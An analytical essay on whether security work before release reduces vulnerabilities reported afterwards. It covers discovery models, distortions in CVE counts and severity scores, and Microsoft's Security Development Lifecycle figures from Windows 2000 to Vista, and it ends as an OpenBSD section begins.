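# How far security work before release reduces the vulnerabilities found afterwards

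## What vulnerability counts measure

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to make a program do something its owner forbids, such as running the attacker's own code. Software makers look for vulnerabilities before they release a product, and outsiders keep looking afterwards, but neither group finds them all. Anyone who sets a security budget needs at least a rough estimate of how many fewer flaws would turn up after release if the maker doubled its security work beforehand. Public vulnerability statistics are hard to use for this estimate because they depend on both how many flaws the software contains and how hard people searched for them.

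Before release, a software maker can have people read the source code for mistakes (a code audit) or run the program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes (fuzzing). It can also add mitigations, which leave bugs in place but make them harder to exploit, for instance by moving a program's data to unpredictable places in memory. After release, many makers run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders for the vulnerabilities they report. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker or finder knows of before the maker has a fix. Most public statistics are based on CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the entries in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Several hundred organisations, many of them software makers, are authorised to add entries.

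### Stock and search

A latent vulnerability is one that sits in the code without the maker's knowledge, and the residual stock is all the latent vulnerabilities in a product on the day of its release. How many of them come to light in a given period depends on the stock and on the search:

expected number found = Σ [1 − exp(−rᵢ × e)], summed over every latent flaw i from 1 to N

N is the residual stock, and e is the effort spent searching during the period, say in hours. The rate rᵢ measures how easily searching exposes flaw i, so a flaw with a rate of one in a thousand per hour takes a thousand hours to find on average. The term exp(−rᵢ × e) is the chance that flaw i is still undiscovered at the end of the period, so 1 minus that term is the chance that somebody found it. Doubling the effort almost doubles the chance of discovery while rᵢ × e is small, but adds little once rᵢ × e is large,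 because the chance is already near 1.

The exponential model of flaw discovery comes from reliability engineering. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, used it to model how flaws survive a run of random tests. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used a version with calendar time in place of effort, in which the chance of discovery over a period Δt is 1 − exp(−Δt/θ) and θ is the average time to discovery. Calendar time can replace effort only while people search at a steady pace, and Rescorla pointed out that his formula overstates the chance of discovery if interest in a program wanes. He also assumed that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next.

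Suppose a product has 1,000 latent flaws and outsiders find 5% of them in a year, so they report 50. The maker then improves its development process and halves the number of flaws to 500. Meanwhile, outsiders put more effort into searching and find 10%, so they report 50 again.

| Case | Latent flaws at release | Share found in a year | Reports | Still latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old process, old search effort | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
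| New process, old search effort | 500 | 5% | 25 | 475 |
| New process, higher search effort | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 |
| Old process, higher search effort | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |

The count is still 50, although half the flaws are gone. Someone who compares the two years would conclude that the new process achieved nothing. The right comparison is with the 100 reports that the old process would have produced under the higher search effort, but nobody observes that number. If all the flaws are equally hard to find, an increase in outsiders' searching to only 2.05 times its earlier level is enough to hide the improvement.

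Flaws vary widely in how hard they are to find, and testing removes the easy ones first, so each further flaw takes more testing to find. Anderson showed that, under certain assumptions, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw falls roughly as K/t, where t is the testing done so far and K reflects the initial quality of the code. Taken literally, this gives a provisional estimate of how much testing before release reduces later finds. If the maker tests for T hours and outsiders then test for e hours in the same way, the outsiders should find about K × ln(1 + e/T) flaws. If outsiders test for as long as the maker originally did, doubling the maker's testing reduces the number of flaws outsiders find by about 42%. The reduction is about 25% if they test ten times as long, and 15% if they test a hundred times as long.

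These percentages are calculated from a model that is generous to the maker in assuming that every tester draws from the same random tests. Anderson himself noted that when one person has tested software until it seems very reliable, a second tester often finds several bugs quickly. Ozment (2007), in *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, gave a reason to expect this with security in particular. Testers inside a company tend to exercise the operations that customers use most, while many vulnerabilities are triggered only by abnormal input that an adversary supplies on purpose. The rate at which a flaw is found can therefore be near zero for the maker's testers and much higher for outsiders.

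In Anderson's example, dozens of in-house testers work on a commercial product for a year, and then tens of thousands of outside volunteers test it. Even if the volunteers, who cannot see the source code, are a hundred times less effective, their total effort soon far exceeds the in-house work.

### Four outcomes

"More secure" can refer to any of four quantities, and security work can improve one of them while leaving another where it was.

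Better development most directly reduces the residual stock of flaws, which can be estimated but not counted. The 2020 paper *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes one method, in which a security review team searches the code and leaves what it finds unfixed, and a quality-assurance team then searches the same code. If the reviewers find 40 flaws and the second team finds 30, including six that the reviewers also found, then the second team found 15% of the reviewers' flaws. Assuming it found the same share of all the flaws, its 30 finds suggest a stock of about 200. The estimate is too low when some flaws are so obvious that both teams find them, and it quickly becomes outdated if developers keep changing the code.

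*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that modern deployed software always contains more vulnerabilities to find. It bases this on the halting problem, the proof that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. Security work is still useful because the vulnerabilities that matter in practice are those a searcher with a realistic budget could find, and a software maker can reduce their number even if it can never remove every vulnerability.

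The reported count is the number of vulnerabilities that people find and disclose after release. Most statistics use it because it is by far the easiest quantity to obtain. In the worked example, it is the quantity that stays the same.

A severity-weighted count gives more weight to a flaw that lets a stranger take over a machine than to one that causes a harmless crash. The weights usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 by combining judgments such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether the victim must do something first. A product with twice as many reported flaws as another may have a lower weighted count if its flaws are less severe.

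An attacker needs time, skill and money to achieve a particular goal, such as reading the messages on a phone. One vulnerability is often not enough, and the attacker may need an exploit chain (several vulnerabilities used in sequence) to get from a web page to control of the device. A mitigation can greatly increase the time, skill and money required without removing any vulnerabilities.

Conversely, a maker can remove many flaws and barely change the effort an attack takes. Anderson's extreme case is a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find any one of them. A defender who spends a million hours finds, by the formula above, about 1,000 bugs, or 0.1% of the total. The reported count rises by 1,000, but the attacker still needs about 1,000 hours, and the chance that the defender has already fixed the attacker's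 bug is one in a thousand.

### Where the counts go wrong

The rules on what gets a CVE entry distort vulnerability counts. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) forbid the numbering authorities to assign a CVE to a flaw that nobody means to disclose, and advise against assigning one to a flaw in a product that was never publicly available. The catalogue therefore omits most of the vulnerabilities that security work catches before release and records those it missed. The same rules advise against treating a way around an imperfect mitigation as a vulnerability, so CVE counts are also a poor measure of whether mitigations work.

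Many flaws never get a CVE entry, even after release. Some browser makers assign no CVE to flaws that their own staff find, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, so a maker that changed this policy would change its count even if its code stayed the same. In open-source software, missing CVEs look more like neglect. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software* (2025) examined 250 security advisories that had no CVE and found no valid reason for the omission in 172 of them. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look for vulnerabilities, lists 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, six of which have public CVEs. A count of zero is therefore hard to interpret. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), which compares systems for isolating AI-written code, gives three possible explanations: the software has no bugs (improbable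 for anything non-trivial), nobody has looked, or somebody found bugs and fixed them silently.

Vulnerability counts also depend on what is treated as one vulnerability. In *Buying Into the Bias* (2013), Christey and Martin, who maintained two large vulnerability databases, considered differences in this unit the most common source of error. One database may give a single identifier to ten vulnerabilities that another lists separately. The CVE rules call for separate entries when a maker could fix each flaw independently, and for a single entry when the numbering authority is unsure, but they leave the final number to the authority's judgment, so practice varies. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, groups many internally found bugs under one CVE.

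Severity scores could correct for some of this if scorers agreed. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the numbering authorities' scores with those of the National Vulnerability Database, long the reference source in the United States. Among flaws that both had scored, 194 of 266 authorities (73%) typically differed from the database on at least one of the eight CVSS metrics. Some authorities were also inconsistent. Microsoft, for example, gave different scores to two entries with identical descriptions. A difference on a single metric can change a flaw's severity category. *AI Code Sandboxes* describes a vulnerability that scored 7.2 ("high") in one source and 9.1 ("critical") in another because the two disagreed on whether an attacker needs local access. Christey and Martin add that scorers often assume the worst when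 a report is vague, so poor reporting inflates severity scores.

A severity label is also a weak guide to how difficult an attack would be. Mozilla rates bugs as high-severity based on how the program crashes, generally without building an exploit to check, and in most cases one such bug is not enough to compromise Firefox. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix, but a poor measure of how much harder Firefox has become to attack.

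Vulnerability counts also don't account for code size. If reports stay at 50 a year while a product grows from one million lines to two million, its vulnerability density (known vulnerabilities per thousand or million lines) halves. Density is the better guide to whether developers now write safer code, while the total better reflects what users are exposed to. Both are hard to interpret when the code changes during the study. Ozment criticised work that combined two versions of a web server, because new flaws were entering the software while the maker removed old ones. New releases also contain old code, and *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) found that this legacy code contributes heavily to the number of vulnerabilities people find in them.

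Differences in how hard people search probably distort vulnerability counts the most. Ozment knew of no vulnerability database that recorded how much effort went into each find. Researchers have used the number of users as a stand-in, but the share of users who look for vulnerabilities differs between programs and changes with fashion. Christey and Martin report that in August 2008 one researcher with a crude but effective method produced a visible spike in the count for an entire class of vulnerability. Counts also rise when a new class of flaw is discovered, because people go back over old code to look for it. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* found that the time between a product's release and its first reported vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar searchers are with the system, so a lack of reports in the first few months may only mean that searchers are still learning it.

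The year 2026 is an unusually large example. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK*, a preprint covering a decade of public records, that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, as AI systems became capable of finding them, and that a growing share were rated critical or high. Careless new code cannot be the whole explanation, because reports of severe bugs that had survived for ten years or more in widely used software also rose several-fold. The records cannot prove that AI search caused the rise, but the formula predicts a jump in finds among decade-old flaws when e goes up and N does not.

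### What a good comparison holds fixed

The ideal test of pre-release security work would take two versions of a product, one built with the extra work and one without, and give both to the same searchers for the same number of hours. Nobody runs that experiment on a commercial operating system. A historical comparison comes closer to it the more of the following it keeps constant:

- the search: who is looking, with what tools, for how long, and how well they know the code;
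- the time since release, so that a product two years old is not up against one that came out last month;
- the counting rules, including what happens to internal finds and how many bugs share an entry;
- the severity scale and the people who apply it;
- the amount of code and what it does, with each flaw traced to the version that introduced it.

Search effort is the hardest of these to control for after the fact. One way to work around the missing data on effort is to compare two bodies of code in the same product over the same months, such as components written under an old process and a new one. The same people then search both with the same tools. They may still search one more than the other, since Anderson notes that experienced testers concentrate on recently added code. But a change in overall effort affects both counts, so it has little effect on the ratio between them.

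## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, from Windows 2000 to Vista

In early 2002 Microsoft stopped work on Windows for ten weeks or more so that its developers could search the code for security flaws. It turned what it learned into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory set of security steps in each phase of software development, and published before-and-after vulnerability counts for several products. All the counts fell, by between 20% and 86%. But most of them compare products released years apart, so they don't separate the effect of the SDL from changes in how hard people were searching for vulnerabilities.

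### From a work stoppage to a process

Windows 2000 came out just as interest in security was growing. The Register's *Windows 2000* (2005) describes a large number of vulnerabilities in it that year, many in its web server, Internet Information Server (IIS). Attackers could break into nearly any company's IIS server within minutes. Gartner, a research firm that rarely warns clients off particular software, advised companies to stop using IIS, according to CyBOK's *Secure Software Lifecycle*.

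Microsoft's early security efforts were small. *The Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner, 2010) describes how the company assigned three program managers to review Windows and later moved on to training and to organised bug hunts. Its security staff thought they had done better with Windows XP, released in October 2001, but the self-spreading attack programs Code Red and Nimda and a flaw in a Windows networking feature changed their minds. In January 2002 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief software architect, sent all employees a memo calling for "trustworthy computing".

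The security push followed within weeks. Developers of Windows Server 2003 and of updates to Windows XP and Windows 2000 stopped development for 10 to 12 weeks, according to *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002). About 8,500 people took the training, and the teams behind SQL Server, Exchange and Office ran similar exercises, Lipner said in CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Windows Server 2003 was already in beta testing, so its developers did security work during the push that should have been spread across the whole project.

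Lipner later held that the pushes brought quick and sometimes dramatic improvements, but that attention to security has the most effect while a product is still being designed. Microsoft launched the SDL in July 2004, according to its *A Decade of SDL*. Lipner called the first version "pretty rough". The company revised the SDL every six months at first, then once a year from October 2007. Michael Howard, a senior security program manager, said in Naraine's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (2005) that by March 2005 the SDL was mandatory for about 90% of the products Microsoft shipped.

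Microsoft released the first products to go through the whole process, including SQL Server 2005, in November 2005 (Microsoft, 2005). The comparisons involving Windows Server 2003 and the service packs (bundles of fixes for a product already on sale) therefore test an early, partial version of the SDL.

### What happens in each phase

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes six phases. In the requirements phase, a product team asks Microsoft's central security team for an adviser, who reviews the plans, sets out the security conditions for release and stays with the team until the product ships.

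In the design phase, the team identifies the components that the product's security depends on. It also lists the parts of the software that an outsider can reach, known as the attack surface. Features that few customers need should be off by default, so that a flaw in one of them exposes few people.

Threat modelling also belongs to this phase. For each component, the team lists the assets it manages and the interfaces through which somebody could reach them, estimates how likely each asset is to be harmed, and chooses countermeasures. For a component that displays pictures from web pages, the asset is the user's computer, the interface is the picture file, and one threat is a malformed file that makes the component write outside its own memory. The countermeasures might be strict length checks and fewer privileges for the component. Based on the model, the team would also give that file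 format high priority for review and fuzzing.

During implementation, developers follow coding standards that steer them away from error-prone constructions, and they search for the mistakes they make anyway:

- Static-analysis tools scan the source code without running it. Microsoft's PREfix and PREfast look for errors such as buffer overruns, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold.
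- Fuzzing often finds errors that static analysis misses, because somebody has to build or configure a fuzzer for each file format and network protocol.
- Trained developers read the code for errors that the tools don't cover, and use what they find to improve the tools.

Heavy use of fuzzing was a recent addition in 2005, so the earliest before-and-after counts are weak evidence about fuzzing in particular.

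The team holds a security push, with another round of code review and testing, in the verification phase, when the software is functionally complete and in beta testing. This timing was originally accidental, because Windows Server 2003 was already in that phase when the 2002 push began. Microsoft kept it because reviewers then see the finished version, including legacy code left unchanged for the new release.

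In the release phase, the central security team carries out a Final Security Review two to six months before the software is complete. The reviewers interview the product team, look again at bugs the team dismissed as harmless, and check whether flaws newly reported in similar software affect the product. For a major release, they add penetration testing, in which skilled testers attack the product as an outsider would. In the support phase, after release, Microsoft traces the cause of each reported vulnerability and may then update its scanning tools or review a whole subsystem for similar mistakes.

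Lipner and Howard report that the central security team, which ran the process, agreed that threat modelling is the most valuable of these steps. It guides the design, reviews and tests, and it prevents some bugs from being written. Bug counts understate its contribution because they omit the bugs it prevents, so the published figures can't confirm the team's ranking. The steps were also introduced at about the same time, so comparing bug counts from before and after can't separate their effects.

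They are blunter about penetration testing, which they say "is not the way to achieve security". They use it to judge whether a product is ready. If the testers find many bugs at the final review, the earlier phases have failed, and the team should repeat them instead of fixing only the bugs the testers found. Finding many flaws with little searching suggests that a large stock remains.

### Windows Server 2003, SQL Server, Exchange and IIS

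Microsoft publishes security bulletins, each of which announces fixes for one or more vulnerabilities. In 2004 Gates released counts of these bulletins, which Microsoft repeated on a company blog. In their first 320 days on the market, Windows 2000 Server had 40 bulletins rated critical or important and Windows Server 2003 had nine. SQL Server 2000, a database product, had 13 bulletins in the 15 months before its Service Pack 3 and three in the 15 months after. Exchange 2000, a mail server, had seven in the 21 months before its Service Pack 3 and one in the 21 months after. Both service packs contained the results of a security push, which for Exchange included an eight-week code review, according to *Exchange 2000 SP3 Posted* (Bekker, 2002).

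Lipner and Howard repeated all three comparisons a year later over different periods: one year for Windows, 24 months on each side for SQL Server and 18 on each side for Exchange. Naraine gave the Windows counts from their paper as 62 and 24. Microsoft later published a count covering two and a half years, which showed a smaller proportional fall.

| Comparison | Unit | Window | Before | After | Fall |
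|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins | First 320 days | 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Critical or important bulletins | First year | 62 | 24 | 61% |
| Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 | Vulnerabilities | First 2.5 years | 84 | 49 | 42% |
| SQL Server 2000, around Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 15 months each side | 13 | 3 | 77% |
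| Exchange 2000, around Service Pack 3 | Bulletins | 21 months each side | 7 | 1 | 86% |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. If both counted bulletins, Windows Server 2003 would have had nine in its first 320 days and another 15 in the next 45. The one-year figures may instead count vulnerabilities, since Howard said in November 2005 that Windows Server 2003 had 63% fewer critical or important vulnerabilities than Windows 2000 in its first year, close to the 61% in the table. If they do, and if the longer count used the same rules, Windows 2000 had another 22 vulnerabilities in the following 18 months and Windows Server 2003 had another 25, so the whole advantage would have come in the first year. The uncertain units make this weak evidence, but the smaller reduction over the longer window is a reason not to extrapolate from the 78%.

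The most striking result is for IIS, Microsoft's web server. It was easy to break into in 2000, but in the two years after the release of Windows Server 2003, Microsoft issued only one bulletin for IIS 6, for a flaw in a component that is not installed by default. Howard, who liked the early count of zero, also wrote that he had no doubt IIS 6 contained security defects.

Chance is unlikely to explain the falls, even with such small samples. If each of the eight Exchange bulletins had been as likely to come before the service pack as after it, one or none would have come afterwards about 3.5% of the time. For SQL Server, three or fewer of 16 would have come afterwards about 1% of the time. The service-pack comparisons also benefit from most of the code staying the same. But the product was older in the second period, and in Anderson's model flaws come to light more slowly as testing accumulates,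 so the number of bulletins would probably have fallen somewhat even without a security push.

A bigger problem with the Windows comparison is that Microsoft's bulletins for all its products also fell over the period. There were 100 in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003), and Naraine gives 51 for 2003 and 45 for 2004. Windows 2000 therefore spent its first year in the record year, while Windows Server 2003 spent most of its first year in one with half as many bulletins. If Windows 2000's 40 bulletins are reduced in line with the company total, they become about 20, and the nine for Windows Server 2003 are a fall of 56% instead of 78%. The same adjustment reduces the fall in the one-year figures from 61% to about 24%. It is crude and may remove too much, because successful security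 work by other Microsoft teams contributed to the company-wide trend.

Joe Wilcox, an analyst at Jupiter Research, questioned the count itself, saying that he and Gates "must have a different way of counting", according to Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned*. Critics also pointed out that Microsoft had added an "important" level to its severity scale between the two releases. Howard replied in Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) that the company had re-rated every Windows 2000 bulletin from the period under the newer rules. That makes the categories comparable, although Microsoft did the re-rating itself and benefited from it.

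Part of the fall in severe bulletins comes from flaws that remained in the code but did less harm. *Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2003) reports that in July 2003 Microsoft patched a flaw in a Windows component that converts HTML files, and rated it critical in general but only moderate on Windows Server 2003. The flaw still counted towards the total, but not towards the number of critical and important bulletins. Its lower severity left customers better off but did not reduce the number of flaws remaining in the code.

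### Vista against XP

Windows Vista, released to business customers at the end of November 2006, was a fuller test of the SDL. Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft, compared Vista's first year with Windows XP's. The table from his report in Microsoft's *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1* lists 36 vulnerabilities fixed in Vista and 65 in XP. ITBusiness.ca reported that 30 known flaws in Vista and 54 in XP remained unfixed at the end of each system's first year.

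Press accounts disagree about XP's total. Computerworld gave 129, including 54 flaws without a fix, which would mean Microsoft had fixed 75. Jones's table lists 65 fixed flaws, so the total is 119, and 129 looks like an error. *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, a companion post by Jones's Microsoft colleague Wilson, lists 68 fixed flaws for XP, which would make the total 122. Vista's total was 66, about 45% lower than either 119 or 122.

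Users objected that XP had changed a lot since 2001, especially with Service Pack 2 in 2004. Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count* describes Jones's response, a comparison of Vista and XP Service Pack 2 during 2007.

| Measure | XP | Vista | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed, first six months | 36 | 12 | 67% |
| Flaws fixed, first year | 65 | 36 | 45% |
| Known flaws without a fix after one year | 54 | 30 | 44% |
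| Security updates, first year | 30 | 17 | 43% |
| Days with an update, first year | 26 | 9 | 65% |
| Flaws fixed in 2007 (XP Service Pack 2) | 56 | 45 | 20% |
| Critical or important flaws fixed in 2007 (XP Service Pack 2) | 50 | 36 | 28% |

The 2007 comparison is the most informative of these because it covers the same calendar months, with the same tools and much the same community of searchers, but it still has biases in both directions. XP Service Pack 2 had already benefited from Microsoft's new security work, so the comparison understates the gain over software built the old way. InternetNews' *Has Microsoft Made Security Strides?* reports Microsoft's claim that Service Pack 2 had half as many critical vulnerabilities in its first nine months as Service Pack 1 or Windows 2000 Professional. XP had also been on the market for more than five years, so searchers had already removed many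 of its easier flaws. However, Vista was new and had few users, which biases the comparison in its favour.

According to eWeek, Howard had predicted a significant drop in vulnerabilities for Vista compared with XP Service Pack 2 and Windows Server 2003. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture* (Howard, 2008), he put the reduction from Service Pack 2 at about 50% and noted that Vista achieved it despite having more code. Jones's numbers for 2007 don't support a reduction that large, and 50% is much closer to the gap between Vista and the original XP in its first year.

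Some of the flaws that outsiders found in Vista were older than the SDL. In 2007 attackers exploited a buffer overrun in the way Windows handled animated cursors. Vista was vulnerable even though Microsoft had overhauled its graphics system. The faulty code was already in Windows 2000, Howard explained in Redmond Channel Partner's *Why Vista Was Vulnerable* (2007). For Vista, Microsoft had banned functions such as strcpy, which copies text without checking whether it fits, but this error remained. Reviewers are supposed to catch such errors during the security push, which covers legacy code for this reason.

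### How much of the fall the process explains

All these figures come from Microsoft. No comparable Windows release was developed without the new process over the same period, so we can only check how well the other explanations fit the figures.

Low adoption fits Vista's early vulnerability counts fairly well. Dave Marcus of the security company McAfee told SC Magazine that Vista's uptake was far behind XP's at the same age and that he knew of no business running it. Michael Cherry of the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, commenting on the six-month figures in Redmond Channel Partner, was not convinced that enough people were looking at Vista yet. Jones's own figures give some support to both. Microsoft fixed 12 flaws in Vista's first six months and 36 in XP's. Subtracting these from the one-year totals leaves 24 and 29 for the second six months, so Vista's count went from 67% below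 XP's to 17% below. This would be expected if searchers needed time to get to know a new system, as *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* found they do.

The count then jumped just after Jones's one-year window closed. Vista received no updates in December 2006, according to Wilson, so the nine extra fixes in calendar 2007 (45, against 36 in Vista's first year) must come from December 2007. Nine is three times the monthly average for the first year. Eric Schultze of the patch-management company Shavlik told SC Magazine that Vista received more patches that month than any other operating system. He said he could also make the statistics look very bad for Microsoft.

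The surge of attention to Windows security is a better explanation for the Windows 2000 comparison than for the Vista one. XP's first year, from October 2001 to October 2002, did overlap with the aftermath of Code Red and Nimda and with Microsoft's own security push. But Russ Cooper, who edited a Windows security mailing list, called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year" for vulnerabilities in the existing Windows systems.

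Because of the push, XP's public record may leave out some of its flaws. Microsoft's third service pack for Windows 2000 contained more than 50 security fixes, only about half of which related to published bulletins, according to Cherry (2002), in *Third Service Pack for Windows 2000*. The rest seem to have come from the code review. Lipner said that many of the changes from the push also went into XP's first service pack. If Microsoft fixed flaws there without announcing them, XP's count of 65 is too low, and Vista improved on XP by more than the public counts show.

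Microsoft moved to a monthly patching schedule between XP and Vista, which is the main reason the number of days with an update fell by 65%. Packing more fixes into each update was not a major reason for the fall in the number of updates, since in Jones's figures XP's updates fixed 2.2 flaws each on average and Vista's fixed 2.1. One customer told Microsoft that each patch event cost £30,000, and a company blogger calculated from this that Vista saved £480,000 a year. The monthly schedule would have produced most of that saving even if Vista's code had been no better.

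Security researchers may also have moved on to other targets. Microsoft reported in 2007 that vendors' products had more than 3,400 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of the year, while the share in operating systems was falling. It suggested that researchers were turning to applications because operating systems had become more secure. If that is right, Vista's count fell both because it had fewer flaws and because researchers searched it less, which was partly a result of the security work.

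Jones, defending Microsoft, accepted that a patch count "can't measure the absolute 'security'" of a system, but asked whether an administrator would rather deal with ten vulnerabilities a year or a hundred. In Microsoft's *Windows Vista - 6 Month Vulnerability Report*, he answered the complaint about scrutiny by arguing that if researchers examine Windows more closely than other systems, Vista's low count is all the more impressive. This is a fair point when Vista is compared with Linux or Mac OS X, but it doesn't help when Vista is compared with XP, because the worry there is that few people were looking at Vista. When others called Vista's result a fluke, Howard pointed to SQL Server, where vulnerabilities had also fallen, according to Microsoft's blog. His reply is stronger than Jones's because low adoption of Vista can't account for a fall in a database product that was already in wide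 use.

Wilson added evidence about severity. In 12 of the 23 bulletins for Vista up to January 2008, Microsoft stated that the flaw did less harm to people who used the computer without administrator rights, and Vista made it easier to work that way. Microsoft rated one browser bulletin critical on XP but only important on Vista, because Vista ran the browser in a restricted mode. Wilson also reported 60% fewer malware infections on Vista than on XP Service Pack 2 in the first half of 2007. Infection data are closer to what customers care about, but they too depend on adoption because, as Marcus pointed out, malware writers have no reason to write for a system that nobody runs.

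In March 2011 Microsoft published an *SDL Progress Report* covering 2004 to 2010 (Microsoft, 2011). According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Releases First Ever Security Development Lifecycle Progress Report*, Microsoft's report concluded that secure development finds vulnerabilities earlier and offsets the expense of dealing with them late in development or after an attack. McGraw (2011) remarked in *Microsoft SDL report card* that press coverage concentrated on the adoption of data execution prevention and address space layout randomization. The first mitigation stops a program from running data as if it were code, and the second makes memory locations unpredictable. A vulnerability count would not show the success of either.

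One participant in the mailing-list discussion that followed argued that neither the number nor the types of flaws in Microsoft's products had changed much. Christey (2011) replied that the underlying errors had shifted towards less familiar ones, such as the use of uninitialised data, but that Microsoft's advisories used vague terms such as "memory corruption", which led people to assume the problem was always the same. If Christey was right, the SDL may have removed the classic buffer overruns while searchers moved on to types of flaw that its tools did not yet cover, which could have kept the total level.

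For outside evidence, Lipner prefers a set of fuzzing tests by the independent researcher Dan Kaminsky. *A Decade of SDL* reports that these tests showed a significant reduction in discovered vulnerabilities. Such tests can hold search effort constant, which the public counts cannot, but they cover only the kinds of flaw that fuzzing exposes.

The evidence supports a real reduction, but a smaller one than Microsoft's headline figures. The falls of 75% or more come from short periods or small samples, and the Windows figure also uses a baseline from a record year. Compared with XP Service Pack 2 over the same months, the reduction was 20% to 28%, which is the gain from a more complete process over a partial one. The reduction compared with software built entirely the old way was probably larger, perhaps a third to a half, but nobody has measured it cleanly.

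### What it cost

Microsoft never published a full account of what the SDL cost. Its best-known figure is $200 million for the security review of Windows Server 2003, which covered training and code review and delayed the release by about a year. Training then became a yearly requirement, typically lasting half a day according to Lipner and Howard. More than 15,000 developers had received it by the time of InternetNews's report. Lipner and Howard say the benefits, such as fewer patches and more satisfied customers, outweigh the costs, but give no calculation.

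The published numbers allow a rough estimate of the cost per bulletin avoided. Windows Server 2003 had 31 fewer severe bulletins than Windows 2000 in its first 320 days, so if the review caused the whole difference, Microsoft paid about $6.5 million for each bulletin it avoided. If the decline in bulletins across the company would have happened anyway, the review prevented only about 11, at some $18 million each. Over two and a half years the difference was 35 vulnerabilities, or $5.7 million each. These figures overstate the cost, because the same review also improved XP and Windows 2000, and later versions of Windows kept code that Microsoft cleaned up in 2002.

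## OpenBSD's long code audit

By the rough estimates above, Microsoft paid millions of dollars for each bulletin it avoided. How much protection that money buys depends on whether software has few enough latent flaws that each fix leaves attackers noticeably less to find, or a practically endless supply, so that they will just find another. OpenBSD, a free operating system, is a good test because its developers have searched its source code for security flaws since the 1990s. Over one 7.5-year period, reports of its oldest flaws fell by about half. But the decline was slow, new code brought new flaws, and in 2026 an AI model found a flaw that had been there for 27 years.

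### Rescorla's case against bug hunting

In 2004 Rescorla argued that the evidence did not show any net benefit from finding and publishing vulnerabilities in released software. His argument runs as follows:

1. Publishing a flaw does harm, even if a fix comes with it. Many users install fixes slowly, and attackers who learn of the flaw from the announcement break into their machines. Call the cost of these break-ins C_pub.
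2. Keeping quiet does harm only if somebody malicious finds the same flaw. That person exploits it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, until word gets out and the public attacks follow anyway.
3. Publishing therefore reduces the expected cost only if p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub, where p is the chance that somebody malicious rediscovers the flaw.
4. If the software has far more latent flaws than people will ever find, p is close to zero.
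5. If searching were using up the flaws, people would find fewer of them in a given version as time went on. A constant rate of discovery would suggest a huge stock and a tiny p.

The condition in step 3 is hard to meet. If secret exploitation adds 10% to the damage from public attacks, publication is worthwhile only when rediscovery is at least 91% likely. Rescorla doubted that secret exploitation adds even that much, because break-ins alert administrators and knowledge of the vulnerability leaks, by one estimate within about a month.

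Rescorla's comparison of harms doesn't apply to work done before release, when no user is running the vulnerable code and a fix gives attackers nothing to exploit. He noted that the comparison changes if a software maker can fix flaws without disclosing them. But his claim about the stock of flaws matters just as much before release, because an audit barely hinders attackers if flaws are as plentiful and hard to find as in Anderson's million-bug example.

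He also cited OpenSSH, the remote-login program that OpenBSD's own developers maintain. Their audits had missed several recently discovered flaws that came from the original SSH code.

### What his data could exclude

Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities that later became the National Vulnerability Database. He chose four operating-system versions and fitted a straight line to the number of flaws found in each quarter after release. A negative slope means discovery slowed.

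| System | Flaws | Years from release to May 2003 | Slope (flaws per quarter, each quarter) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | 111 | 6.8 | +0.06 | 0.11 |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | 106 | 7.0 | −0.07 | 0.05 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | 39 | 3.2 | −0.31 | 0.21 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | 51 | 2.8 | −0.63 | 0.42 |

None of the slopes differs significantly from zero, so the data can't rule out a constant rate of discovery. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out fast depletion. For Red Hat, which averaged fewer than five flaws per quarter, the range within two standard errors of the estimate runs from a slight rise in the quarterly count to a fall of about 1.5 flaws each quarter.

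When Rescorla sorted flaws by the year they entered the software, discoveries clearly declined for only one of the four years, 1999. When he pooled all 1,391 usable flaws, discoveries did decline, and the average time to discovery was 48.6 months. At that rate, people would find half the flaws in about 2.8 years. He considered this too fast, because the records covered only a few years and a program released in 2000 could not yet have any old flaws. Flaws rated high in severity took slightly longer to find, 53.6 months on average, so there was no sign that serious flaws would run out sooner.

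Rescorla had no measure of search effort apart from the number of flaws found, so rising effort could have hidden a decline in the number of flaws remaining. He cautiously suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them, and collecting better data.

### The oldest flaws in OpenBSD

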